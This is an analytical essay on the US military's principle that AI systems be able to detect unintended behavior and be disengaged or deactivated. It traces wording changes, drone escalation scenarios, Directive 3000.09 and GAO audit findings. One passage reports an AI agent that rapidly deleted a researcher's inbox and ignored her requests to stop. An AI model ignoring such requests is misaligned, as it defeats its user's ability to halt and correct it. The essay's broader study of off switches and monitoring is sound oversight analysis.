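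The Pentagon's own news service published a similar sentence later that month but left out deactivation. In Vergun's article, the guidelines include ensuring that systems "have the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviors" and that senior officials review high-consequence applications. The article also prints paragraph J in full further down. Someone may have corrected the summary to fit the new wording, or simply shortened it. The shorter version is still too strong, because the declaration gives detection, like deactivation, only as an example of a safeguard.

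### Endorsements and meetings

The revised declaration won support much faster than the first version. At the first version's launch, a State Department official said the United States wanted support from Asia and Latin America and "not just a NATO buy-in", according to Kahn. That version had no public support from either group for more than eight months. Vice President Harris then announced more than 30 endorsements eight days before the date on the revised text, so those governments had presumably seen and accepted the new wording before its release.

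In January 2024, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, said the declaration had 51 endorsers and that the list went beyond "the usual suspects" (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration*, 2024).

| Date | Endorsing states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | none besides the United States | Depp |
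| November 1, 2023 | 31 or 32 | Kahn; Steene and Jenks |
| Mid-November 2023 | 47 | Vergun |
| January 2024 | 51, including the United States | DefenseScoop |
| March 2024 | 54 | Akin Gump |
| End of 2024 | 58 | Palayer and Bruun |

The two figures for November 1 may differ only because one includes the United States. Kahn's article also gives 49 in late January 2024, after Horowitz had said 51, probably because it used an earlier count.

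The supporters came from all five of the UN's regional groups and included Japan, Singapore, Malawi, Libya and the Dominican Republic. But in March 2024 Depp noted that Norway, a NATO member, hadn't signed, and neither had the Philippines, where he thought the United States might want to base autonomous systems. Norway had already accepted NATO's governability principle, so the declaration's shut-off clause would have added nothing to its commitments, but the Philippines had no such principle. Depp also warned that talking only to countries that already agree "does little to change behavior".

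The endorsing states first met in Washington on March 19 and 20, 2024. According to Akin Gump, 161 people from 60 countries took part, and the states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. According to Palayer and Bruun, one group, on accountability, dealt with training and documentation, and another, on oversight, dealt with legal reviews, bias and supervision by senior officials.

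The assurance group matters most for the governable principle because its subjects included testing, safeguards against errors and "human override capabilities", the last of which the declaration doesn't mention. The group might have produced a practical standard for stopping a system, which the text alone could not supply. The declaration allows for such a standard, and in principle for restoring the firmer clause, because the endorsing states promised to "refine these measures or establish additional measures" as they saw fit.

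The Political Declaration process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which Horowitz wrote with Kahn after leaving the Pentagon, indirectly confirms this. It refers to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that the REAIM summits take over some of it. The United States doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn its endorsement. The other governments' public promises also stand, but those governments no longer have an American-led forum in which to compare how they keep them.

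### The present American position

In October 2025, the Trump administration's delegation told a UN committee that the United States continues to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". In the same speech, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the delegation called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies counterproductive. It didn't mention the Political Declaration.

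The administration then voted against a UN resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported an earlier version the year before. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee approved it on November 6, along with a second resolution that the United States and Russia also opposed. The full General Assembly adopted the military AI resolution in December by 167 votes to 5. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the other four votes against came from Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, and it imposed no rules on weapons.

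American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American forces. To show that the United States needed no such supervision, their *Explanation of vote* cited the Pentagon's adoption of ethical principles for AI, which include the governable principle in its 2020 wording. It also welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN". The declaration is that kind of engagement, since it is voluntary and the United States wrote it, but the diplomats didn't mention it. The UN Secretary-General's report on military AI, published a few months earlier, had listed the declaration among the main initiatives in the field.

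In February 2026 the United States also declined to endorse the closing document of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, as did China. Only 35 countries endorsed it, compared with about 60 for each of the earlier summits' documents. According to delegates in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. The document, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a better shared understanding of the risks of military AI, including "loss of control or escalation", neither of which the Political Declaration mentions.

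## Does it matter that the later texts dropped "escalatory" and "automated"?

Dropping the two words barely changed the principle's literal meaning. The shut-off clause still covers the same range of behavior, and either a person or a machine may still stop the system. In practice, though, an engineer working from one of the four later texts has no reminder to plan for escalation or to ask whether a person could stop the system fast enough. Even so, the board's fuller wording would not have guaranteed that a system could be stopped in time.

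The table compares the six wordings part by part. The text of the board's draft comes from Nextgov, the text of the February declaration comes from Inside Unmanned Systems, and the other quotations come from official copies.

| Text | Duty-holder | Verb | What to detect | Trigger | Who stops the system | Is the ability to stop it required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, 2019 | nobody named | "should be designed" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | the AI, read literally | yes |
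| Defense Innovation Board, amended, 2019 | nobody named | "should be designed" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "human or automated" | yes |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | "The Department" | "will design and engineer" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended behavior" | not stated | yes |
| NATO, 2021 | "Allies and NATO" | "commit to ensuring" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended behaviour" | not stated | no, "such as" |
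| Political Declaration, February 2023 | "States" | "should design and engineer" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended behavior" | the AI, read literally | yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "States" | "should implement" | "unintended consequences", as an example | "unintended behavior" | not stated | no, "for example" |

### The loss of "escalatory"

The board's "or other" already covered all other unintended behavior, so dropping "escalatory" did not change the trigger's scope. None of the six wordings covers escalation that was ordered, because that behavior is intended.

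The later texts no longer name escalation among the failures that developers should design and test for. The word "escalatory" suggests flying a drone opposite another drone to see how each responds to the other. Without that word, a team that tests its drone alone on a range, against trucks and fences, may never think to do this, because "unintended behavior" is too broad to suggest any particular test.

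Readers in 2019 noticed the word "escalatory." A summary published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) described the clause as a fail-safe for systems showing "unintended escalatory" behavior, leaving out the words "or other." Klare wrote that the principle was of particular concern to the arms control community because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, especially a nuclear one.

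Documents related to the later texts still mention escalation, but in a different role. In NATO's published summary, the word "escalate" appears only in a remark that AI will speed up the threats the alliance faces. According to an American fact sheet on the declaration, which Steene and Jenks quote, AI could help leaders avoid unintended escalation by giving them better information sooner. Both points are reasonable, but neither identifies anything for an engineer to guard against.

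In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board also asked the department to consider technical safeguards for AI systems that "foreseeably have a risk of unintentional escalation". It thought digital systems were more likely than physical ones to escalate rapidly. None of the later texts singles out systems at risk of unintentional escalation, although the declaration's call for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications" might lead a careful reviewer to check for that risk.

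Naming escalation might have achieved less than the board hoped. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue that armed forces cannot test or train for the way rival swarms of autonomous weapons will interact, because nobody can work out all the possible outcomes. An army doesn't have its enemy's software, so it can only test its drones against guesses about how the enemy's drones will behave.

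Naming a hazard can still lead to limits on what a system may do, even if no test can prove the system safe. Sam White, writing for the US Army War College, says that commanders must become "architects of restraint" before the fight begins. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, recommends that military planners concentrate on the quality of decisions and the control of escalation, not just on how platforms perform. Engineers would have had a similar task under the wording that included "escalatory".

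### The loss of "human or automated"

A clause that doesn't specify who or what stops a system allows a human or an automated stop without requiring either. Journalists and analysts have interpreted the principle differently. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Pentagon had adopted a blanket policy under which a human monitor can override the AI at all times, but the adopted wording doesn't include this guarantee. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, written about the board's version, concluded that there had to be an off switch, but that a machine might have to trigger it without any human intervention.

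Nathan Strout's *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (Navy Times, 2020) cites the removal of this phrase as an example of a change that could be contentious among people worried about military AI. They lost less than it seemed, though, because the board's wording, "human or automated", never guaranteed that a human would be the one to stop the system.

Dropping "automated", like dropping "escalatory", in practice removed a prompt. A contractor who reads "human or automated" has to think about which kind of disengagement to supply, and a reviewer can ask why the contractor chose it. If the text says only "the ability to disengage", the contractor can fit a recall button without considering an automated mechanism. Whether the button is good enough depends on how fast the system can go wrong.

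### The case for automatic stops, and the case against

Speed is the main argument for letting a machine stop a weapon. Altmann and Sauer estimate that a person can take part only where a side can tolerate communication delays of up to a few seconds and a few minutes of thought. Many fights between autonomous weapons would be too fast for that. Designers could slow the weapons down until people could keep up, but Brookings points out that this would often defeat the purpose of having them.

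The number of machines adds to the problem. As armed forces hand over more tasks, CNAS (2026) expects that people will be unable to supervise everything the AI does and will have to trust it. It also describes a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began rapidly deleting her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. Unlike a typed request, a cut-off on separate hardware, of the kind Milo Medin described to reporters in 2019, does not have to pass through the software that is misbehaving.

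Automated pricing and trading offer some evidence on when people can step in. Altmann and Sauer recall that in April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. This took weeks, and one of the sellers eventually noticed and intervened before anyone bought the book. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, by contrast, automatic circuit breakers suspended the high-speed trading.

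Markets later added circuit breakers for individual stocks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes a military equivalent that would temporarily restrict AI-driven operations at signs of dangerous escalation. Paul Scharre, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, also favors circuit breakers. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, he considers a total ban unrealistic and expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed.

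The most common drawback of automatic stops is false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone patrol meets rival drones 1,000 times a year and that one of these meetings would turn into a runaway exchange of fire. A cut-off that trips by mistake in 1 percent of the harmless meetings would stop the patrol needlessly about ten times for each runaway exchange it prevented. A needless stop hardly matters on a quiet night, but after ten of them the operators may well disable the cut-off.

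A more capable monitor might make fewer mistakes, but it would need examples to learn from. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that engineers would have to train AI for nuclear early warning on simulated data because real attacks are too rare to provide training data. A monitor trained to recognize escalation between machines would have much the same problem.

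Enemies can also set off an automatic stop on purpose. NATO's strategy warns that hostile states and groups will probably try to exploit defects in allied AI. The Arms Control Association asked for an automatic shutdown on loss of contact, which would keep a lost drone from flying into a battle but would also let anyone with a strong enough radio jammer ground the whole patrol. If the rival's movements trigger the stop instead, the rival can learn which ones do so.

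The most serious objection is that the cut-off could trip during a real attack, which would produce the same signs that trigger it, such as a rapid exchange of hostile moves. Disarming the patrol then would leave the base exposed when it most needs defending. The cut-off may also make a crisis less stable. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, warns that drone swarms could create "use-them-or-lose-them situations" between nuclear powers. A commander who expects the cut-off to freeze the swarm would have one more reason to launch it early.

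The best reply is a cut-off that stops only some of the swarm's actions. Altmann and Sauer mention that a swarm could respond to signs of an attack by evading or counterattacking. The cut-off could block the counterattack until a person approves it, while still letting the drones evade. In the terms of the governable principle, this is disengagement without deactivation. It limits the damage from a false alarm or an enemy's trick, though drones that can only evade will still lose to drones that shoot.

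People have a good record of preventing escalation when they have time. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Both superpowers had several such false alarms, and Altmann and Sauer point out that people could double-check them because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Horowitz warns that an officer who trusts an AI system too much may not overrule it the way Petrov did, but also that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that cost lives.

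The choice between a human and an automatic stop depends mostly on the time available. A person who can doubt the machine is more useful than any threshold set in advance if there is half an hour to decide, but is no use if there are only three seconds.

### Two patrols at a border

Suppose the base's drones now carry weapons, and the country to the east flies a similar patrol on its side of the border. Each government has programmed its drones to answer any hostile-looking move with a slightly stronger one, hoping to deter the other. One morning an eastern drone swerves toward the border to avoid a flock of birds. The times below are invented and allow half a second for each move.

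| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The eastern drone swerves toward the border |
| 0.5 seconds | The western drone turns to face it, and an alert appears on the western operator's screen |
| 1.0 second | The eastern drone switches on its targeting radar |
| 1.5 seconds | The western drone calls up the rest of its patrol |
| 2.0 seconds | The eastern drone locks its radar on the western one |
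| 2.5 seconds | The western drone fires a warning shot |
| 3.0 seconds | The eastern drone fires to hit |
| 8.5 seconds | The western operator's recall takes effect |

The operator needs eight seconds to notice the alert, understand it and send the recall, less than the minutes Altmann and Sauer allow for thinking. The recall still arrives 5.5 seconds after the eastern drone has fired. If each move takes d seconds, the alert comes at d and the shot at 6d, so the recall arrives in time only if d + 8 is less than 6d. That requires each move to take more than 1.6 seconds, over three times as long as it does here.

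A simple chip in the western drone could let it make two stronger moves in a row, then block any more until a person approves. If the chip needs 0.1 second to act, it would take effect at 1.6 seconds, after the drone has called up its patrol. This would prevent the warning shot, so the eastern drone would have nothing further to respond to, and the operators on both sides would have time to find out about the birds.

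Whether the governable principle applies to this exchange depends on what "behavior" means. If it means the conduct of one machine, the principle does not apply under any of the six wordings, because neither system showed unintended behavior. The western drone turned, called for help and fired exactly as its designers wanted, and the opposing system also acted as designed.

If "behavior" includes the joint outcome, the trigger is met under all six versions, because neither government wanted a firefight over a flock of birds. The grammar slightly favors excluding the joint outcome, since every version refers to behavior that systems "demonstrate". But the board's word "escalatory" supports including it, because nobody can tell whether a move is escalatory without looking at the other side. The board's footnote about AI reacting to AI supports including it too. Deleting the word therefore didn't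 shorten the list of covered behavior, but it removed the best clue in the text that "behavior" includes what two machines do together.

The choice of reading matters more for an automatic cut-off than for a human operator. An operator can press a recall button whenever the screen looks alarming, however "behavior" is defined, but the designers of a cut-off have to build the definition into the device beforehand. If they define unintended behavior as a departure from the drone's program, the cut-off will never trip in this case, because neither drone departs from its program.

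The other half of the principle helps somewhat. A firefight is plainly an "unintended consequence", so under the Pentagon, NATO and February declaration wordings the drones need some ability to detect and avoid one, even on the narrow reading of "behavior". The board's "harm or disruption" would also cover the loss of a drone. The November declaration lists the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences only as an example of a safeguard. A crude detector would be enough here, since the chip only has to count moves.

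Even if "behavior" is read broadly, the texts call for different measures. Taken literally, the board's draft and the February declaration make the AI responsible for stopping, so the chip fits them better than the button. The board's amended text allows either, and the Pentagon's wording probably does too, since it doesn't specify. NATO's members could also choose another step, such as an order to hold fire. Under the November declaration, a state could decide that the right safeguard is to keep its drones ten kilometers from the border. That might be the best option, because the danger Altmann and Sauer describe comes from swarms deployed close together.

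None of the six wordings specifies how quickly a stop must take effect, so an army with only the eight-second recall could comply with the board's amended text and still end up in a firefight. Restoring "human or automated" would not fix this, and requiring both kinds of stop would help only if the automated one were fast enough.

One side's cut-off also works only if the other side's drones then stop too. The eastern drone stopped because it was programmed to respond to moves and there were none. If it had been programmed to treat a pause as an opening, the western drone would have been an easy target. Altmann and Sauer see this as the weak point in the comparison with the stock market, where one authority can enforce shared rules on everyone. Rival states have no such authority above them. They considered an agreement between the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous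 weapons, but doubted that any state with such weapons would accept the loss.

Horowitz suggests a more modest step, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum where states share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy, to reduce the risk that an accident leads to escalation. In the border case, the two governments could use the forum to tell each other what a swerve does and doesn't mean.

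He also gives reasons to doubt that such a runaway exchange is likely, at least with nuclear weapons. Armed forces want their systems to work, they test them strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. This should make them wary of a program that answers every move with a stronger one. But he acknowledges that both sides of the debate rely on logic because there is no practical evidence yet to settle it. The danger also requires two similar opponents, and Altmann and Sauer note that it would not arise against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

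### A decision aid that recommends escalation

A commander at the same base uses software that compares possible responses to a crisis. When the eastern country begins an exercise, the software recommends moving a missile battery to the border. Its designers built it to rank options by military advantage, and by that measure the recommendation is correct. The commander approves the move, and the eastern country interprets it as preparation for war.

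An off switch is little help here. Anyone has time to close the program, but by then the commander has already read the recommendation. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations from such a system can bias a decision-maker toward acting. It is also doubtful that the clause applies. The software did what its designers intended and a human decided on the move, so this looks like intended escalation, which no version covers. To bring it under the clause, a reviewer would have to argue that a consistent tendency toward escalation is itself unintended behavior.

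With "escalatory" in the text, a test team would have had a clear reason to check whether the software favors escalation. The team could run it through a few hundred invented crises and count how often it recommends the more aggressive option. The board knew that such tools would be hard to check. Its supporting document says that a decision aid constantly fed new data may have no "ground truth" to compare its output with, and that people need to understand the logic of recommendations that look unorthodox.

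Decision aids can also calm a crisis. Horowitz argues that if software detects a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to think before they respond. A rule that made every such tool shut itself off at the first sign of escalation could take that time away. A narrower cut-off, similar to the one the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes, might work better. The software could stop ranking options during a crisis but keep displaying the reports it has collected.

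### Weaker, or only more flexible?

The case for flexible wording is good up to a point. The patrol drone needs a stop that works in a second or two, the decision aid needs a test for bias, and payroll software hardly needs either. The board accepted this. Its supporting document quotes an American statement from 2016 that there is no "one-size-fits-all" standard for human judgment over autonomous weapons, and the board asked the department to sort its uses of AI by risk, with more caution for those that could do the most damage. *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* calls sorting by risk one of the board's "most thoughtful and most consequential recommendations". Steene and Jenks defend the November declaration on similar grounds, matching safeguards to consequences.

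Strict wording can also slow software development. In CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, Morgan Dwyer asked whether the department should treat the board's principles as strict requirements or as "more flexible features", in the style of modern software development. She pointed out that the board had also urged the department to develop software faster, and that the two aims might conflict.

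But this argument justifies NATO's "such as" and the declaration's "for example" much better than it justifies the two deletions. Neither deleted phrase required engineers to use a particular design, so removing them added almost no flexibility.

A better argument for dropping "escalatory" is that naming one failure can make readers forget the others. The 2019 CNAS summary, for example, reduced the clause to escalation alone. An engineer who read the clause that way might overlook a failure that doesn't escalate a conflict, such as a drone crashing into a village. But the Pentagon could have addressed this problem by adding a second example.

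On balance the principle did become weaker, though by less than a comparison of the texts suggests. Losing "escalatory" matters more than losing "human or automated", because "escalatory" pointed to a danger that a team testing one machine at a time will miss, while the other phrase didn't require either kind of stop in particular. The department could make up for both losses without rewriting the principle by requiring every program to record how long its system would take to cause serious trouble and how long a person or an automated control would take to stop it. If the second time is longer, the program would have to explain why.

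## Does the Pentagon follow the principle?

The governable principle is still official Pentagon policy, but little public evidence shows whether the people who build military AI follow it. Since 2020 the department has added a plan, a toolkit and a revised weapons directive that all refer to its AI principles, but the office that promotes them is short of staff. Congressional auditors surveyed ten AI projects in 2025, and three of the officials who replied didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The answers reported in the press don't show whether anyone could stop those systems.

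### From one sentence to 64 tasks

The 2020 wording describes what the department's AI should be able to do, but not who should check it or how. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks began to address this in a memorandum on May 26, 2021. It reaffirmed the five principles and set six priorities, or "tenets", for what the department calls Responsible AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

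The tenets cover oversight, troops' trust in AI, development and purchasing, the requirements for new systems, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. The tenets on trust and requirements matter most for stopping a system. The trust tenet calls for "real-time monitoring", which supports the half of the governable principle about detecting problems. The requirements tenet matters because contractors build what the requirements specify. If the requirements for the patrol drone don't mention a recall command, the contractor has little reason to supply one.

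In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the tenets as an outgrowth of the earlier ethical principles. She said that people building AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets were important, but that the tenets weren't rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, not a department instruction.

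The department's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 used firmer language. It stated that all DoD components (the department's main parts, such as the Army or an intelligence agency) "must ensure" that their AI capabilities align with the ethical principles. The Pathway divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to particular offices. It put the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced Shanahan's old center in 2022, in charge of guidance, but left the components to carry out most of it. The Air Force, for example, has to make sure that someone can call back its drones.

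Progress has been slow. CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway was published, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how governable the department's AI is, because a task might be anything from hiring a specialist to writing a test method.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had started sooner. In March 2020, a month after the Pentagon adopted the principles, it began working out how to apply them to its own prototypes and purchases. Its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* describes the result, a set of worksheets published in November 2021. The worksheets list questions that vendors, military partners and program managers must answer while they plan, develop and deploy a system.

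Unlike the 2020 sentence, the worksheets require particular people to apply the principle at a particular time. A company selling the unit a patrol drone would have to put its answers in writing before the drone flew. But without adequate testing, the company could describe its recall command accurately and still not know whether it works when an enemy is jamming the radio.

DoD's later *Responsible AI Toolkit* covers the whole department. It aims to offer "a wide array of considerations" and links each stage of a system's life, from design to use, to the ethical principles. The toolkit is a resource for project teams, but some can't use it where they need it. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps official told the auditors that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. This is a problem because teams are likely to do much of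 their most sensitive work on weapons there.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The department has a stronger rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It issued the directive in November 2012, more than seven years before the AI principles, and a new version in January 2023. Both versions are meant to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit.

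| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | a timeframe that fits the commander's and operator's intentions | a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't stay within them | "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" |
| Operator's controls | "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | the same requirement |
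| Override | supervised weapons let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" | the same, for "operator-supervised" weapons |
| AI ethical principles | not mentioned, because they did not exist yet | the use of AI in these weapons must be consistent with them |

The rule on ending engagements is more exact than the governable principle in one respect, because it depends on limits that someone can write down and a machine can measure, whereas "unintended behavior" is open to argument. Adding a geographic area in 2023 made the rule more useful. If the patrol drone carried a missile and had permission to attack vehicles that broke through the fence, the 2012 version would let it attack one several miles down the road if it did so quickly enough, while the 2023 version would require it to end the attack or get an operator's input.

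Under this rule, a drone that can reach its operator may ask for instructions instead of ending the attack, but one whose radio link is jammed must end it. This is in effect automated disengagement, and the department required it long before it deleted "automated" from the board's wording.

The directive is weaker on human override, since neither version requires that an operator be able to override every autonomous weapon. It does encourage supervision, because certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attacks can skip a review by senior officials. That review happens before development and again before fielding, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

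The requirement for deactivation procedures applies more widely, but it doesn't specify when they have to work. A crew that can switch off a missile's seeker on the launch rail has a deactivation procedure, even if nobody can intervene after launch. The board described the same problem in its footnote about weapons that cannot be called back.

The 2023 version of the directive states that the use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles", and the governable principle is one of the five. This gave the principle's 2020 wording more force for weapons by making it part of a standing directive. It also means that if a future secretary rewrote the shut-off clause, the requirement for weapons would change without anyone amending the directive.

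The department also removed the word "human" from "human operator" in 2023. This time the deletion did not change the meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The directive is much narrower than the principle and excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. The patrol drone in the first section carries no weapons, so only the governable principle applies to it. Excluding cyber is more worrying. Medin told reporters in 2019 that simple stops would be hardest to apply there, and Scharre expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest.

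### What the auditors found in ten projects

GAO's study is the best public evidence about what happens inside projects. The Senate asked for it in a report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill, and the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. One official from each answered questions about one AI project between June 12 and August 14, 2025. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing, tactical decision aids and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence.

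The table gives the main answers, as EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny report them.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | seven yes, three didn't know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | six yes, four no |
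| Does guidance provide for oversight bodies? | nine had set them up or started to |
| Does guidance provide for oversight activities? | seven had taken steps |

Neither these answers nor the officials' remarks in the three press accounts mention the governable principle. The survey covered the tenets, and a tenet such as monitoring overlaps only partly with the principle. No official is quoted as saying that a system had an off switch, lacked one or had failed a test of one. The results therefore don't show whether the department follows the principle, though several are relevant.

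The answers on monitoring are the closest to the principle. An operator can't call back the drone without knowing that it has left the fence, and an onboard chip can't end the chase unless something measures the drone's position. The three officials who said they didn't know may have been on teams that hadn't decided, since Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the question should come up early, because monitoring is much easier to design into a system at the start than to add later. The seven who answered yes were predicting that there would be monitoring, which doesn't by itself give anyone the power to intervene.

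The four projects without matching requirements are harder to interpret. An engineer can build in a stop for ordinary safety reasons without having heard of the tenets, as makers of rockets and target drones have done for decades. But if the requirements do not include the stop, the department has no contractual standard to test it against, and a contractor can remove it to save weight or money.

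The six teams that identified risks had at least started the catalogue of possible failures that the board wanted engineers to begin with, so it would also be a mistake to count their projects as the bad ones. The four teams that had found no risks may have had safe software or may not have looked very hard. The second explanation would be alarming in a project such as automatic target recognition.

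An Air Force official said that the companies supplying some AI models did not disclose the models' data, algorithms or other characteristics. An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because an operator who can't see why the tracking software ranks one target above another will find it harder to recognize unintended behavior, and engineers will find it harder to set the threshold for an automatic stop.

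GAO warned that these results don't represent the whole department. The ten projects are fewer than 3 percent of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. The officials surveyed were also describing their own projects, and they answered before the department released its new AI strategy in January 2026, so their answers don't reflect any effect it has had.

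### A lapsed council and seven empty posts

The survey took place while coordination across the department had broken down. The Responsible AI Working Council had brought the components together since May 2021, but it held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told the auditors they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others while it set up its oversight. The council has met again since, but it has no charter defining who does what or how often, so GAO considered it "at risk of lapsing again".

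A drone's engineers can install a recall command without a council, but they need one, or something like it, to learn when another service's recall command has failed and why. The department has also never published a common test for an off switch, and a working group of this kind would be well placed to write one.

CDAO is also short of Responsible AI staff. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's finding that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during its reorganization. The three staff don't have to review 378 projects by themselves, because the components do most of the work. But the Responsible AI staff know the guidelines, and officials told GAO that better access to people with that knowledge would help them apply AI responsibly.

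CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the reorganization moved it further from the top of the department, under the official in charge of research and engineering. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of CDAO said the move sent "strong signals to the department" that applied AI was a priority. He meant that adopting AI was the priority, and the office now concentrates on carrying out the new strategy.

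GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the department had done neither by October 22, though that was only eight days after the report came out.

Other watchdogs have found similar weaknesses in related areas. The Department of War Office of Inspector General concluded that CDAO had been developing AI strategy and policy but that "action is required" to ensure effective governance. A separate GAO report of June 30, 2026, covered the Pentagon's independent weapons testers, who judge whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. It found that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the testers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The testers matter for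 governability because the principle calls for AI that fulfills its "intended functions", and somebody other than the manufacturer has to check that it does.

### What the January 2026 strategy did to the principles

Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One paragraph is meant to clarify "Responsible AI", and its heading calls for less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism".

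The paragraph bars the department from using AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and requires it to use models whose makers don't restrict lawful military applications. It doesn't mention detecting faults or stopping systems. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

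The strategy does not name or withdraw the five principles. It orders CDAO to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with the memorandum, which could lead to changes in the principles or in the documents built on them. Nine months later, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements the ethical principles, and reported no decision to rescind or replace them. The principles therefore seem to remain in place, with the 2020 wording of the shut-off clause, although the department leaders' main statement on the subject no longer mentions them.

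The governable principle doesn't conflict with the new paragraph. A recall button is not ideological tuning, and it doesn't restrict what the department may lawfully do with a drone, because the department's own operator decides when to press it. A supplier's usage policy can impose such a restriction. If a model refuses a task because its supplier has forbidden it, the company rather than the chain of command has set the condition for stopping. The principle has never required that kind of stop, so CDAO could align its guidance with the memorandum without changing the shut-off clause.

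Other parts of the strategy could weaken the principle more. The strategy's memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles, the 2021 memorandum, the Pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, not statute. As written, the board's authority seems broad enough to excuse a project from a requirement that rests on them alone, though the memorandum doesn't mention using it that way.

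The strategy also calls for the latest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. An off switch that worked with the old model may not work as well with the new one. If the software that steers the patrol drone changes every few months, the drone may behave differently and end up in situations where the recall signal is weak, or past a threshold that engineers chose for the previous version. The team would need to test the off switch again for each update, and would have less than a month to do it.

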